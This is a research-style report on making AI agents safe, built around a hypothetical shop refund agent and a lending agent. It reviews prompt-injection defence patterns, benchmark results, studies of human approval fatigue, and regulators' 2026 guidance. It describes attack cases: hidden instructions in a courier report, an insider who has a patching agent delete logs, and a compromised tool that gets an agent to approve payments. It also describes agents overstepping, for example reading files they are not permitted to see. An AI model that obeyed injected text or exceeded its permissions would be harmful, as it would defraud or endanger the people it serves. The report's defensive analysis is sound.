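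Advocates of fixing the workflow in advance model their approach on the software on modern airliners that prevents a pilot from banking or pitching too steeply. A pilot preparing to land can still judge the wind and runway length, but should be able to flip only certain switches based on those judgments.

The analogy does not fully support the article's strictest claims. Software that limits an aircraft's bank angle still lets the pilot choose the route and the order of manoeuvres, so it is more like an access boundary than a fixed workflow. The article also offers no measurements. But the strict version, in which code chooses every step, would suit an auditor well, because the auditor could benchmark the whole sequence in the same way as the $100 check.

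Under the strict version, the refund agent's model would read the customer's message and fill in a form with the order number and one of six complaint types. Code would then handle the rest of the process. For "arrived damaged", it would always ask for a photograph, so two customers with cracked kettles would no longer get different treatment by chance. Treatment could still vary with how the model fills in the form. If it filed "the lid doesn't fit" under "changed my mind", the code would run the wrong workflow.

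### Two patterns between free choice and a fixed workflow

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) look for designs that keep some of the model's flexibility. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, but think agents built for one application can. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that follow this rule to different degrees, and reason through ten example applications without running experiments.

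In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a list of predefined actions and never sees what the action returns. The refund agent's list might be "show order status", "explain the returns policy", "open a damage claim" and "pass to staff". For the cracked kettle, the model would choose "open a damage claim" and supply the order number. Code would then check that the order belongs to the customer and ask for a photograph. An instruction hidden in a courier's report couldn't influence the model, because the model would never read the report. It wouldn't read the order either, so it couldn't notice if the order didn't include a kettle.

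One of the ten examples is a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest comparing each message with a list of approved requests and blocking any that differ too much from them, which would also block honest requests that the developers hadn't foreseen. A fraudster might word a message to match an approved request, but the researchers assume that every approved request is safe to carry out. "Issue a refund" isn't safe in that sense, because the customer gains from it. The shop would have to leave refunds off the list or keep using its policy engine to check them.

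In the plan-then-execute pattern, a simpler form of CaMeL's approach, the model lists its steps before it reads any untrusted data and can't add to them later. The refund agent's plan might be to read the order, read the courier's report and refund $64. A hidden instruction in the report to refund nine other orders would have no effect. But the shop would pay the $64 even if the report showed that the kettle had arrived intact. The payment could depend on the report only if the plan included a branch, and the report's author could then influence which branch the agent took.

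Like CaMeL, the pattern trusts the user, but a customer of the shop may be a fraudster. The shop could keep customers from shaping the plan by writing one in advance for each type of complaint, but that would be a fixed workflow again.

Fixing the steps doesn't limit what each step can do. For example, an assistant might commit to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injected instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. A fixed workflow therefore also needs an access boundary.

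### Which tasks can be specified in advance

Fixing an agent's steps in advance does little harm to its usefulness if the steps rarely depend on what it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think most email and calendar requests are like this. A database assistant loses more, because it can no longer look at a result and decide whether the result answers the question. If an assistant that searches a user's files is limited to a list of fixed actions, the people who write the list have to do most of the work, and the assistant loses most of the benefit of using a model that understands loose descriptions.

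Tasks that involve operating a computer screen are even harder to plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that plans for the office tasks in AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls, while its own plans for screen tasks averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches. The screen plans have nearly one branch per call because the agent needs a way to recover whenever the screen isn't as expected.

For the shop, the answer depends on how many cases fall outside the list. Suppose its complaint types cover 80% of a million claims a year, and each of the other 200,000 takes a staff member five minutes. That is about 16,700 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time jobs, compared with about fifty if staff handled everything, so the fixed workflow saves money. However, if customers can choose their complaint from a drop-down list on a web form, the shop might save nearly as much without a language model and would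 not need the agent.

Researchers have measured some of the losses. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans first, with and without information-flow rules. It also compared concrete plans, which name the actual tools, with abstract ones, which software has to match to tools later. These are the shares of AgentDojo tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Type of plan | Without information-flow rules | With information-flow rules |
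|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Abstract | 14.1% | 6.7% |

Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs with concrete plans and no flow rules, and in none under the other three designs. On this benchmark, adding flow rules to concrete plans stopped those remaining attacks but lowered the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. A shop would notice the lost work before any benefit from the rules, though they may still be worth having against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

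Other designs lose less. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a drop of 13.9 points on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under strict enforcement, and CaMeL's average loss on a different benchmark was 21.6 points. AgentDojo may make all of these designs look better than they are, because its tasks are short and predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that require the agent to adapt as it goes. Under attack, an undefended GPT-4o completed around half the tasks on both benchmarks. Most of the defences tested kept task completion above 50% on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn every defence built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Not all of these defences fix the plan in advance, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about fixed workflows.

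### Loosening the design with human approval

A company that finds its rules too strict usually lets a person approve actions they would block. *Bounded Agents* simulated a person approving some of the blocked actions, and the loss shrank from 13.9 points to 8.6. The simulation shows how much work approval can recover, but not whether a real person would refuse a bad request.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to strict designs. Many commercial agents without such rules ask a person before each risky action, but benchmarks assume that someone always says yes and count no cost for asking. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, propose this measure instead:

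TCR@*k* = share of tasks completed with at most *k* human approvals per task

When *k* is zero, the agent has to finish the task without any approvals. Earlier studies compared strict agents at *k* = 0 with undefended agents that had unlimited approvals. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals for both and found that basic information-flow rules reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo, with no loss of completed tasks.

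Their own agent, Prudentia, has the rules available when it plans and can ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. For an email with a ten-item to-do list, the user answers one question instead of ten. Fides, a similar system, needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals. But a user who vouches for the email also vouches for any instruction hidden in it, so that one answer needs more care than each of the ten would.

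### What approval rates can and can't show

Approval is only a safeguard if the person pays attention. In August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests at 97%, up from the 93% it gave in May. These rates are consistent with people clicking without reading, but don't prove it. Suppose a share *q* of requests deserve refusal, and the reviewer refuses a share *d* of those and approves everything else:

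approval rate = 1 − *qd*

A 93% approval rate could mean that 7% of requests are bad and the reviewer catches them all, or that 14% are bad and the reviewer catches half. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful programmer would approve nearly all of them.

Measuring *d* requires planting requests known to be bad. Anthropic did this in a study with paid testers and found that *d* was only 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Refusals fell over a session, which is consistent with fatigue, though people who click quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner. Anthropic published the study to support a product that replaces manual approval.

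Users may also review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A user may reject a plan because it is poor work rather than dangerous, but still has to read it to do so. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

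Independent research supports part of this account. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence, so respondents may have been less careful than they reported. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

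Users can't always tell from an approval request what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the request hid what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The paper examined only reports of harm, so it can't show how often approval works.

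Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but their block rate was 20 percentage points lower, which fatigue alone doesn't explain.

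They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Asking people less often didn't make them stricter, although eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and some of the actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups aren't perfectly comparable.

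### Asking about fewer things

A company can relieve its reviewers by using a sandbox to limit what an agent can reach, while leaving the agent free to choose its next step. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure accidents, and other companies' work may need more exceptions to the sandbox's limits.

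Commercial products often make this harder than it needs to be. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that the only alternative to manual approval is often a second model that reviews each action, and that users may have little or no control over that model. The requests could also be more informative. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while fuller displays accompany file edits and whole plans.

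Experienced Claude Code users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising this way suits a programmer watching a screen. The shop's agent, however, pays refunds in seconds with nobody watching, so any human check has to come before the payment.

The number of cases the shop sends to staff therefore matters as much as the rule that sends them. A staff member who reviews 300 large refunds a year, about one a day, can read each claim properly. If a tight workflow sends 200,000 claims a year to staff and nearly all are honest, reviewers will have little reason to expect the next one to be false. The shop could plant a few false claims in the queue each month and count how many its staff refuse.

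## What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Under several official texts from 2026, companies should restrict what an AI agent can reach, which may suggest that regulators are converging on the access boundary. Such convergence would help a company most if officials accepted a sound boundary in place of evidence about the agent's decisions. The legal force of each text also matters, because a company doesn't have to follow one that is advice rather than a statute.

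### The six cyber agencies

The most detailed advice on access is in the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published in May 2026. It is meant for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and is not binding.

A company should apply least privilege, giving each agent only the rights its task requires, and withdraw any extra rights as soon as the sub-task that needed them ends. Each agent should also have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys. The company should keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. If the shop's refund agent and goodwill agent shared one login, the company couldn't tell from the payments log which of them had paid a customer, and a thief who stole the login could act as either agent.

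The agencies also want a central policy engine to check identity and authorisation for every request. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent that installs security patches write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both.

Checking only the agent's identity would have allowed that deletion, however often the engine repeated the check. The engine must also identify the caller, and the agencies recommend checking the caller against approved groups of users or agents. They also recommend that the engine hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

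Some constraints should be impossible for the agent to override. It shouldn't be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs, and the people who design or run the system should decide which actions need human approval. This is close to what Anderson asked of a reference monitor.

Besides hard rules, the agencies recommend statistical filters, a second agent that checks new tasks against company policy, and monitoring for bias and for gradual changes in the agent's goals. They also tell companies to confirm the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. A shop that followed this advice would have to check the refunds themselves as well as the code that limits them.

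The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, and should first consider whether a repetitive process could be simplified or dropped. The refund agent is a borderline case. A wrong $64 refund does little damage, but the agent reads customers' names, addresses and orders. Using a lending agent would clearly go against the advice, even with a perfect access boundary, because the agent reads credit files and its refusals affect people's lives.

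Part of the agencies' reason is that they don't trust the available tests. Results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and the agencies think the resulting gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Until methods improve, they want companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. That supports the case for boundaries, but the agencies also conclude that companies should keep agents away from sensitive work altogether.

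### NIST and Singapore

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's standards agency, and private companies mostly follow its publications by choice. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work, so an auditor can't test a company against it.

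In the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre invited comments on how a company should identify its agents, grant them rights and trace their actions. The paper focuses mainly on existing standards such as OAuth, which applications already use to give one service limited access to another. Such standards support arrangements like the refund agent's 30-minute token.

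NIST's control overlays are closer to something an auditor could use. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal bodies must apply to their own systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. The catalogue already contains controls on least privilege and on enforcing access decisions, so an agent overlay could specify which ones an assessor should test and how. But the overlays are meant for security, and an agent's honest mistake, such as misjudging a cracked kettle, isn't a security failure.

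Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework first asks organisations to assess and bound the risks in advance by choosing suitable tasks and limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.

Singapore treats the boundary as an early design decision. It then asks for human approval at significant checkpoints, testing before launch, monitoring in use, and information and training for the people who use the agent. A company that sets the boundary well is still expected to test and monitor the agent, and it remains accountable for what the agent does.

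### Neither the agent nor its guardrail is a "model"

American banks have long had supervisory guidance on checking the software they use to estimate quantities such as a borrower's chance of default. The Federal Reserve revised it in April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates.

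The definition excludes simple arithmetic. It also excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins their design or use. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Suppose a bank runs the lending agent with the $5,000 limit and has it consult a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model, but not the agent that decides what to do with the score or the code that enforces the limit.

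The guidance excludes rules only when no statistical theory underpins them, and not every guardrail meets that condition. A $5,000 limit just compares two numbers. A rule that blocks any applicant whose estimated chance of default exceeds 8% is equally deterministic, but it depends on a statistical estimate, so the bank would have trouble arguing that no statistical theory underpins it. Boundaries made of fixed limits and permissions therefore fall outside the guidance more clearly than boundaries that depend on risk scores.

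The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the revised guidance with the 2011 version. The 2011 guidance defined "model" in a way that could be read to cover a wide range of quantitative tools, and it called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new guidance sets no schedule for reviews.

The same footnote tells banks to use their general risk management and governance practices to choose controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover, and Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that agents are not exempt from supervision. Including agents in the guidance would add little obligation, because the agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or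 unsound practices.

The agencies left fixed rules out of the text because methods for checking statistical estimates don't suit such rules, and they left out agents because the technology is changing quickly. Neither exclusion implies that the agencies approve of deterministic guardrails or that a fixed rule makes an agent safe.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC said it plans to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects comments and creates no rules. The FDIC has separately asked for views on how it examines banks' technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC describes agentic AI in that request as part of a changing threat landscape and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

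### What bank examiners look for

US bank examiners were asking about agents before any framework existed. In June 2026, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, described a central concern that AI systems might do or access more than they are meant to. Examiners also asked whether banks had "kill switches".

Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October regulators were asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, and whether the bank can trace and audit the agents' decisions. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so they are better evidence of the questions some banks received than of settled policy.

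On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for artificial intelligence. The framework is the closest of the American texts to the boundary view.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may document before deployment what a system is and isn't designed to do, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested". If the system acts outside its approved purpose, an examiner may treat this as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable".

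Suppose the lending agent is allowed to open only the applicant's own credit file, but it also opens her business partner's file and makes a more accurate decision as a result. This would count as a success in a test of decisions, but an examiner applying the OCC's principle could count it as a failure.

However, an agent that stays within its approved purpose can still treat an applicant unlawfully. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that errors in lending or collections may break existing fair-lending and consumer protection laws, whether or not a bank uses AI.

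Steptoe also reports that the OCC believes one round of validation may not be enough for systems that produce nondeterministic outputs or change through new prompts or supplier updates. One test followed by change control is usually enough for a $5,000 limit written in ordinary code, so the OCC's doubt applies mainly to what the model decides within that limit.

An approved purpose also covers more than an access boundary does. If a bank approves an agent only for internal research, the OCC suggests reviewing it again before customers see its work. Code can keep the agent out of the customer messaging system, but it can't stop an employee from pasting the agent's answer into an email to a customer.

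The OCC's framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative risk tiers. The tier depends on the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how explainable the output is, and where the system came from. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that the scope of the system's permissions matters as well as its autonomy. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

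A bank can therefore reduce an agent's risk by removing permissions, for example by letting it prepare payments but not release them. Removing permissions doesn't reduce every risk factor equally. A lending agent that can only approve or refuse applications has very little access, but that limit doesn't make a refusal less serious for the applicant or easier to explain.

The framework also covers what happens after something goes wrong. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists procedures for suspending the system or reversing harm, and records good enough to reconstruct significant actions. For higher-risk uses, Steptoe advises banks to check that reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene, a test that staff approving 200 requests an hour would probably fail.

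The OCC's language is nearly all permissive. The framework creates no new expectations, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It may still have some effect on banks, because examiners' questions give them a reason to have answers ready.

A bank could use its contracts to enforce a boundary that its regulator only suggests. Mayer Brown advises banks to write an agent's limits into their agreements with suppliers, and gives the example of a customer service agent that may answer account questions but may not waive fees or issue refunds. The supplier would have to report actions outside those limits.

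### Permissions and outcomes in Britain

In July 2026, after receiving 140 written submissions, Sheldon Mills published *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA can accept or reject its seven priority recommendations, so they are not yet binding.

Mills describes five roles a person can have in relation to an AI system. At one end, the person uses AI as a tool. Further along, the AI recommends and the person decides, or the AI prepares an action and the person authorises it. At the far end, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors the outcomes. Mills summarises this as a move towards "setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes".

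Overseeing outcomes is a separate job from certifying the boundary, which the first two items in that phrase seem to support. The Consumer Duty already requires a good deal of outcome oversight, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for their parts of a firm. Mills finds this approach sound and doesn't propose replacing it, and the firms that responded wanted guidance on how to apply it. Firms have reasons to prefer rules they already know, so their support is only modest evidence that the rules will work for agents.

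Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on outside providers. An access boundary could help a senior manager because she can learn exactly how much the lending agent may lend and who can change the limit, even if she can't explain how the model reached a particular decision. She would still be answerable if the agent's decisions harmed customers.

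The review also raises a risk that no single firm's boundary can address. If many firms rely on similar models, those models may react in the same way at the same time. If many savers use agents that look for better interest rates, money could move between banks continuously. This could happen even if every agent acted within its permissions and every firm's certificate was accurate. Mills recommends that the FCA build its own AI-enabled tools to look for such patterns across firms.

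### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It does not define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that lawmakers left the term undefined deliberately, so that the Act would regulate AI systems by what they do and wouldn't need rewriting for each new design.

Under their classification, an ordinary refund agent falls mainly under the Act's transparency rules and data protection law. An agent that assesses creditworthiness or screens job applications is high-risk. The class depends on the agent's field, its actions and whose rights it affects. An access boundary describes the actions but leaves out much about the field and the people affected.

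A high-risk lending agent would have to meet several duties that bear on its behaviour:

- **Logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that someone can identify risks and significant changes.
- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
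- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must reach an appropriate level of each and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life.
- **Substantial modification.** This is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. It leads to a new assessment.

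A policy engine would help with some of these. It can log every tool call, hold an action until a person approves it, and stop the agent immediately. Nannini and colleagues also list limiting privileges outside the generative model as a cybersecurity problem specific to agents. But a $5,000 cap is not evidence that the agent assesses applicants accurately, or that it performs as well in its second year as in its first.

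As of December 2026, none of the high-risk duties applies to the lending agent. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The European standards bodies are drafting standards that turn these duties into specifications, and they aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The draft cybersecurity standard covers where in a system privileges should be enforced. If the final text places enforcement outside the model, the boundary approach will gain official support, though only for the cybersecurity part of the Act.

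### The argument about untraceable drift

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. The Act allows for systems that adapt after release, but it counts unforeseen changes that affect compliance as substantial modifications. A provider that can't trace a change can't tell whether it is one of these.

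Suppose the lending agent refused 12% of applicants when the lender assessed it, and refuses 20% six months later. The applicants may have become riskier, the supplier may have updated the language model, or the agent may have stored misleading notes in its memory. An assessor could confirm that the policy engine still caps loans at $5,000 and blocks access to other people's files, but the lender still wouldn't know which explanation is right.

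The word "untraceable" limits the argument considerably, because an agent isn't ruled out merely for varying from run to run. With good logs and a fixed set of test applications, the lender has a reasonable chance of finding the cause, and can then correct the agent or have the system assessed again. The boundary leaves fewer possible causes to check because it prevents drift from adding new tools or data, but the lender still needs the logs and tests.

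The conclusion is a legal argument that no court or regulator has to follow. Nannini and colleagues worked from the text of the Act and from draft standards of January 2026, most of which were confidential and could still change. When they wrote in April, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the Act's official help desk called its own thinking on them "only preliminary". Still, the Act itself requires consistent performance, so a lender would be unwise to count on the final standards removing that duty.

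They advise providers to start by listing every external action the agent can take, every data flow, every connected system and every person affected, which is close to where a boundary certificate would start. The first three items largely describe the access boundary. The fourth goes beyond it, because software permissions don't record who is harmed when, for example, a loan is refused.

### Where the texts agree and differ

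The table summarises what regulators and standards bodies ask for in each text. The NIST entry combines the agency's agent projects. The table includes the April guidance because its exclusions are easy to misread.

| Text and legal force | Access | Identity | Logging | Human oversight | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners; advice | Least privilege, checked at each request | Separate cryptographic identity for each agent | Full logs that agents can't alter | Approval before high-impact actions | Check important outputs; low-risk tasks only |
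| NIST's agent projects; voluntary for private companies | Existing access controls, with agent overlays proposed | Ways to identify and authorise agents | Ways to trace agents' actions | Links between agents and the people they act for | Outside the main security focus |
| Singapore's framework; voluntary | Limits on tools, data and autonomy | Agents that people can identify and trace | Monitoring in use | Approval at significant checkpoints | Testing before launch |
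| Federal Reserve and partners, April 2026; unenforceable guidance | Agents excluded; general risk management applies | Same | Same | Same | Same, though covered models need comparison with real outcomes |
| OCC examiner framework; no new expectations | Testable limits on data, systems and actions | Who may invoke the system, and who owns it | Records that can reconstruct significant actions | Reviewers who can actually intervene | Existing consumer and fair-lending law |
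| Mills; recommendations, within binding FCA rules | Agreed limits and permissions | Named senior managers stay accountable | Consumers can understand and challenge decisions | From approving actions to monitoring results | Consumer Duty and system-wide monitoring |
| EU AI Act; binding, high-risk duties postponed | Through cybersecurity and risk management | No separate duty to identify agents | Automatic records throughout the system's life | Ability to override and stop | Accuracy and consistent performance |

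The texts agree most closely on access. All except the April guidance, which leaves agents out, support limiting what an agent can do, keeping some record of its actions and letting a person intervene. They agree much less on identity. The cyber agencies specify keys and registers, while the EU AI Act has no separate rule on identity.

Regulators and standards bodies disagree most sharply about which tasks a company should give to an agent. The six cyber agencies, two of which are American, would restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive work. The OCC treats credit decisions and payments as areas where banks already use AI, and suggests stronger controls as the possible consequences grow. Neither text is binding, so an American bank has to choose which to follow. If it has a well-contained lending agent, it could satisfy an OCC examiner while ignoring the advice of its own government's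 cyber agencies.

None of these texts accepts a sound boundary as enough for an agent whose decisions affect people. NIST's work comes closest to ignoring decisions, but only because it is about security. A lender could use the same evidence about its $5,000 limit and access rules for the cyber agencies' recommendations, an OCC examination and part of an EU conformity assessment. The EU assessment would also require figures on how accurately the agent judges applicants, which have to come from the agent's decisions.

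## Harm from actions the boundary permits

Regulators ask about decisions as well as access partly because an agent can do harm without leaving its boundary. Limiting what an agent may do doesn't stop it from using a permitted power when it shouldn't, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on containing agents that write software. Researchers have measured how often agents take actions nobody asked for, but none of the access-control papers in the review cites that work.

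*Before the Tool Call* (2026) is more optimistic about rules. It calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem", and suggests that the mechanism that enforces spending limits can also enforce quality standards. To enforce such standards on the refund agent, the shop would have to write down what makes a refund right in terms that code can check.

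### A refund within the limit to someone not entitled to it

A customer whose kettle arrived intact can claim it was cracked and get a $64 refund. If 3% of the shop's million refunds a year go to false claims averaging $40, the shop loses $1.2 million a year to payments that all passed its checks.

Better rules would catch some wrong actions, because rules can cover much more than amounts. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a company's written policy into a gate on tool calls. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, never from what the agent claims. It cut the share of the agent's record changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in a simulated airline's customer service, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a simulated shop. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates similar policies into a logic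 language, and its engine denied requests for reasons that included ineligibility, missing consent and faulty refund details.

However, the program Yu and colleagues used to count violations checks only the clauses that someone had encoded, so their percentages would not include a refund to a customer who lied about a crack.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, went through the same simulated shop's policy by hand and found 28 requirements. Code could not check any of them from the tool call's arguments alone. Fourteen require looking something up, such as whether the order has arrived. Thirteen depend on what the agent and the customer said to each other, and one depends on both. For example, a customer who cancels an order must either no longer need it or have ordered it by mistake. Code can confirm that the agent recorded one of those reasons, but not that the reason is true.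 None of the 28 requirements depends on whether goods arrived damaged, so the kettle shop's policy would be harder to encode than this one.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the limits of what anyone can confirm afterwards. A program can predict whether a purchase will exceed a budget, then check whether it did. It can only estimate whether the purchase was what the user wanted, because it has no access to the user's mind before or after. The paper also cites an argument from Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour. This argument is weaker than the one about hindsight, since a shop doesn't need a method that works for every possible program. The hindsight argument applies less strictly to refunds than to intentions, because a shop can ask for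 a kettle back and check whether it is cracked.

The best way to check the conversation itself is probably to divide the work between code and a second model. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code computes the facts that records can settle, and the second model reads the conversation and answers a checklist about the rest. To limit false alarms, the designers drop any question that flags more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, because they expect real violations to be rare. But the airline agent that Yu and colleagues tested broke policy in most of the changes it made. With an agent like that, the filter could discard the questions the company most needs.

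Kang and colleagues also tested a model that reads the conversation and guides the agent through the policy. The share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 46% to 62% for the simulated airline. For the simulated shop, it rose only from 59.6% to 61.4%, an increase that chance could easily explain.

A reviewing model still can't see the kettle. The shop could ask one customer in 50 to return the damaged item at the shop's expense. This would help it estimate how many claims are false and might discourage some false claims, but it would still pay most of the ones it doesn't inspect.

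### Misused authority

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers gave the compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to a system folder so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

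The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own right to carry out his request. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it acts with authority from two parties and has no way to keep the two apart. Adding rules about file names didn't solve the problem, because each new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

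Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he can't give it one for the billing file because he doesn't have one. The refund agent's session token similarly limits each request to the signed-in customer's rights. If a fraudster's message makes the agent request a refund on another customer's order, the policy engine denies it.

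That solution works less well inside a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's engineers could rewrite the compiler to use the user's permission for the user's output. But a language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the courier's report as one stream of text, and predicts the next token from all of it. Nothing in that process reliably separates instructions from information.

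David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead.

*AIRGuard* (2026) describes the resulting error as mistaking a suggestion for a justification. A valid email address can appear in a document the user asked the agent to read, even though the user doesn't want anything sent to it. An instruction can also sound like routine setup or an audit but require powers unrelated to the task.

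The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example from procurement. To save time, a company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends requests that make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The company is slow to notice because the logs look like a trusted agent's usual work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to information missing from credentials. Here, they identify the agent to the payment service, but not which person's task the payment is for.

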